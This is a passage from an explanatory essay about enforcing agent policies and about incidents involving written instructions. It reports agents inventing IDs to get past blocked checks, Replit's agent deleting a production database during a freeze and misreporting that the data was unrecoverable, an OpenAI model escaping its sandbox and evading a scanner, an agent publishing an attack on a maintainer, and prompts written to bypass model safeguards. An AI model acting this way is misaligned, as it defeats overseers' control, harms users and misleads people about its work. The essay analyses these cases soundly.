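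A better policy language could solve those problems, but it wouldn't help with "proportionate", which has what Hart called open texture. AWS gives the example of a requirement to act in the customer's best financial interest, which it would leave to the agent's instructions, evaluations and training.

When there is no field to check, a classifier can sometimes stand in for a rule. Microsoft tried this in its bank against people who pressured the agent by falsely claiming authority. On 120 new cases, both a stricter prompt and a classifier stopped every improper request. But the agent mishandled 47% of the legitimate cases with the stricter prompt, compared with 27% with the classifier and 27% with neither. The classifier's decisions are still a model's estimates, so this result doesn't prove that it will stop every improper request in the future.

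### When blocking is not enough

An agent can also fail to recover when software blocks an unsafe action. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call the loss in task completion a "verifier tax". When blocked, the agents invented customer IDs to get past the identity check, and they kept inventing them after the software blocked those attempts too. The study used two fairly small open-weight models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

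Agent-C, another system in the survey, avoids the problem by intervening while the model is still writing the tool call, so that the model produces a permitted call instead. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that the loss comes from leaving the agent without a permitted next step. When the shop's software rejects an unconfirmed refund, it should therefore also tell the agent to send the customer the confirmation button.

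### Which text should prevail

Once a rule exists both in English and in code, the two can disagree, and somebody has to decide which one counts.

Some engineers would use the written specification only as a source for enforced rules. Microsoft argues that an instruction in a prompt can't bind the agent because it sits in the same stream of text as the user's messages and possibly an attacker's. An enforced rule produces the same decision every time, and a security team can keep all such rules in one place. Enforcement also suits rules that must hold in every case, not just on average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

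The opposing view is that the prose must stay authoritative, because code captures only the part of the intention that its author thought of. Microsoft's own demonstration supports this. The check for deposit accounts worked exactly as written, but no coded rule covered the unprotected loan records. They were a violation only because the bank also had a general requirement in English. Prose also has to govern whatever the policy engine can't express, which for a refund agent includes most of what customers would call good service.

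There is a stronger case for treating the prose as the authority on what the rule is, and the code as the authority on what the agent can do at the moment of payment. The software should block a refund even if the agent can cleverly argue from the wording that it is allowed. But if the shop later finds that the software allowed the toaster refund against the intent of the rule, the software is wrong, even if the proof about it is sound.

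When the written rule is the authority, however, a shop can claim after each dispute that it intended whatever meaning suits it. So when the shop decides that each refund needs its own confirmation, it should change the English as well as the code: "Before each refund, get the customer's confirmation for that item." Otherwise the next person or model to translate the rule will have to guess what it means again.

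## Incidents and court cases involving written instructions

Many people first read an agent's instructions after something has gone wrong. They then use the text as evidence of what the agent was supposed to do, who wrote its rules, and perhaps why it acted as it did. The text is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted than of the other two.

### Grok's system prompt

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody edited the system prompt of Grok, the bot that answers posts on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed the fault, and it was gone after a few hours.

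In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, Grok's developer, xAI, blamed the episode on an unauthorised prompt edit. The edit, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out that xAI didn't disclose who made it. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

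Outsiders could not verify most of this because xAI had not been publishing the prompt. The company then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invited the public to comment on every change.

An early test of xAI's openness about its prompts was an answer in which Grok questioned the established death toll of the Holocaust. When The Decoder (2025) reported on the answer, xAI had not clarified whether the edit of 14 May caused it, though it later blamed that edit. Another possible cause was an instruction in the published prompts to be "extremely skeptical", which techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* describes. Reading the prompts can't settle which explanation is right, but publishing them lets anyone with access to the same model test the question with and without that instruction.

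Later in 2025, xAI reversed further prompt changes after Grok gave racist answers, according to The Decoder. The reversal shows that the company suspected the wording, but not that the wording was the whole cause. Neumann and colleagues note that after the May incident, the model needed further adjustments even though xAI had reversed the edit.

Prompts are more conclusive evidence when they contain explicit instructions for the bad behaviour. Lin and colleagues cite Grok persona prompts, exposed in August 2025, that included instructions to be a "crazy conspiracist" who believes in a secret global cabal. If that persona tells a user a conspiracy theory, the model is following its instructions.

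### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells a coding agent that builds whole applications from a conversation. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, his project's instruction file, `replit.md`, prohibited changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that on the ninth day of his trial he discovered the agent had wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

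Lemkin posted screenshots throughout. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". The evidence for the deletion therefore doesn't rest on Lemkin's account alone. The application was a demo that contained real data.

The rule in `replit.md` was easy to check, since anyone with the full trace could look for Lemkin's permission before the deletion. The freeze was also just an instruction, not a technical lock. Lemkin concluded that Replit could not enforce a freeze, and the agent broke one again in their first exchange on 20 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

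Many reports repeated the agent's own explanation. When Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the database without permission, it said that it had, and that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty. We can check the breach against the instruction file, but we have no way to check the claim of panic, which the model wrote afterwards in reply to a leading question and which may have no connection with whatever produced the command. The agent also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he then restored it. He later told Fortune that he would no longer accept such statements from the agent without checking them.

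The agent's reference to `replit.md` is also weak evidence that the model had the file in its context when it ran the deletion command. The reference shows that the file's content was available when Lemkin asked, but determining whether it was available earlier would require a log of when the file was loaded.

Replit responded mostly by enforcing limits on the agent. It had used one database for previews, testing and production, and it began to separate these uses automatically. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

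### An OpenAI model with conflicting instructions

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Lemkin's rule conflicted with another instruction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case with such a conflict. In one evaluation, an internal model built to work alone for very long periods entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement.

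OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox, which was supposed to block external access, and then posted the result publicly.

Posting to GitHub clearly violated the instruction to post "only to Slack". The model instead followed the contest's submission instructions, which have no authority over what OpenAI's models may disclose. A sentence telling the model to ignore the contest's submission procedure might have prevented the post, though OpenAI reports no test of such wording.

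Earlier models had given up on the pull request because they couldn't get out of the sandbox. An auditor who counted only public posts would have recorded those models as compliant, even though they had apparently tried to post too.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly but could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen the pull request and six later record submissions cite it. Outsiders can therefore confirm the post, but OpenAI's account is the sole source for the instruction to use only Slack.

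OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs and that training could improve this, but it doesn't claim that forgetting caused the GitHub post. The model may have forgotten the Slack instruction, or it may have remembered it and given the contest's instructions more weight. There is better evidence that the model acted deliberately in another incident, when it evaded a security scanner. It wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was working around the scanner. These statements are stronger evidence than the Replit agent's explanation because the model wrote them during the run, not afterward.

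### A persona file and an attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors (PC Gamer). The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

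The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later and released the agent's persona file, `SOUL.md`. Shambaugh reproduced the file and parts of the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator described the project as a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running autonomous agents.

| Line in `SOUL.md` | Conduct | Comparison |
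|---|---|---|
| "Push back when necessary." | The agent answered a closed request with a public attack. | The line encourages a response but doesn't specify what kind. |
| "Charm over cruelty, but no sugarcoating." | The post attacked Shambaugh personally. | Most readers would see a breach, but no procedure decides it. |
| "Don't be an asshole." | The same post. | The same problem. |
| "Everything else is fair game." | The agent published without review, by the operator's account. | Allowed. |

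The file has no rule on writing about real people or on getting approval before publication. The last of its lines in the table is a default clause, so the lack of a rule counts as permission. A reviewer reading the file in January could have pointed this out without predicting that anyone would be attacked.

Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent with such a persona would write the post. He is struck by how ordinary the file is, with none of the usual tricks for getting a model past its safety training. But the file can't be the whole explanation, because by Shambaugh's account the agent made no other attacks and later published an apology. The operator had also given it instructions outside the file, including to blog frequently and to answer comments itself ("you respond, dont ask me"), and these may have mattered more than the persona.

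Nobody can say with confidence who wrote the file. The agent had permission to edit it, in the line "This file is yours to evolve." The operator doesn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a human wrote some lines, while others read like a model's work. The agent's published copy matches the operator's, except that it lacks the last several lines. A dated version history would have answered most of these questions.

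Shambaugh puts the probability at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. His evidence for autonomy is a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. However, only the agent's actions on GitHub are on record. The archived copy of the operator's statement contains the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. If the operator did direct the attack, its cause was an unpublished private message, and the persona file explains very little.

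### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, and the airline refused.

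In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision relied largely on a screenshot of the chatbot conversation that the passenger, Moffatt, had kept. The tribunal called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay a total of $812.02.

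The linked page didn't help the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The refund shop would face a similar problem if its agent promised a customer a refund for a clearance lamp. The ban in `refund-policy.md` might show what the shop intended, but the customer would have read the agent's message.

No system prompt played any part in the decision. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. The decision leaves open whether the chatbot used a language model at all, and the wrong answer could have come from an outdated script that an employee wrote. The decision therefore doesn't support Lin and colleagues, who say that the chatbot invented a refund policy and present the case as one of several failures that point to missing safeguards in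 the prompt.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in December 2025, and its reported reasoning also did not rely on a prompt. A user named Liang sued the developer of a general-purpose chatbot that had given him false information and promised him compensation. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that the AI could not make a binding promise and that Liang had shown no actual harm. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the court also found the developer had taken reasonable care by using common technical measures and warning users about errors. The courts in both countries examined the company's care and the customer's loss.

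### Convictions for writing system prompts

System prompts were central to a criminal case in Shanghai. The defendants ran AlienChat, a companion app launched in June 2023 that connected users to a language model from abroad. Police opened an investigation in spring 2024 after users complained about the characters' replies, according to El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026). In September 2025, a district court sentenced two people, one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months, for producing obscene material for profit.

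The court found that the chatbot's developers had "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" of the model, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The defence didn't deny the edits, but its lawyer argued that they were meant to make the companion livelier and more human, as etnet's *內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026) reports. The court replied that the output was highly controllable and predictable, and that the defendants had real control over it.

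Those prompts could show what the defendants had asked the model to do, and the prosecution also had evidence that the model had done it on a large scale. Police took 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classified 3,618 of them (29%) as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users.

The appeal took most of 2026, partly because the court wanted expert opinions on technical questions (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*). On 3 December the appeal court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material but left the sentences unchanged, according to the defence lawyer quoted in 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). The district court had accepted that private chats weren't dissemination in the typical sense.

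A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, rejected a similar defence from six people who had built a chatbot that generated obscene images. They pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the requests, but the court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, according to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). The judge cited the defendants' repeated rewriting of the system prompts, along with other technical methods, as evidence that they had turned a general-purpose model into a tool for the crime. All six were sentenced to between three and four years in prison, and none appealed.

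Lin and colleagues conclude from the Shanghai case that legal responsibility falls on whoever controls the system prompt. This goes further than the reported reasoning in either case. Both courts looked at control over the output, and the prompt was one of several means of control. Neither court decided whether someone would be responsible if they edited a prompt without running the service, or ran the service on somebody else's prompt.

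### Counting cases and explaining them

The Shanghai police could calculate a rate because they drew a random sample, although it covers only paying users of one app. The other incidents became known because somebody complained, took screenshots or chose to publish. Users have no reason to post when an agent respects a freeze, so Lemkin's experience doesn't show how many other Replit users had their freezes respected. Even a hundred similar reports wouldn't give a failure rate unless we also knew how many times users had imposed a freeze.

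One confirmed breach refutes a vendor's claim that its agent never breaks a certain rule. Finding the cause of a breach usually takes a controlled experiment, but the circumstances of an incident are hard to recreate. OpenAI replayed some of its own incidents to test a new monitor and cautioned that the model might not repeat the same actions, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the incidents. For the matplotlib case, a researcher could give an agent several hundred rejected pull requests, with and without "Don't stand down" in its persona file. But the operator had switched between models from several providers, so the researcher would first have to find out which model wrote the post.
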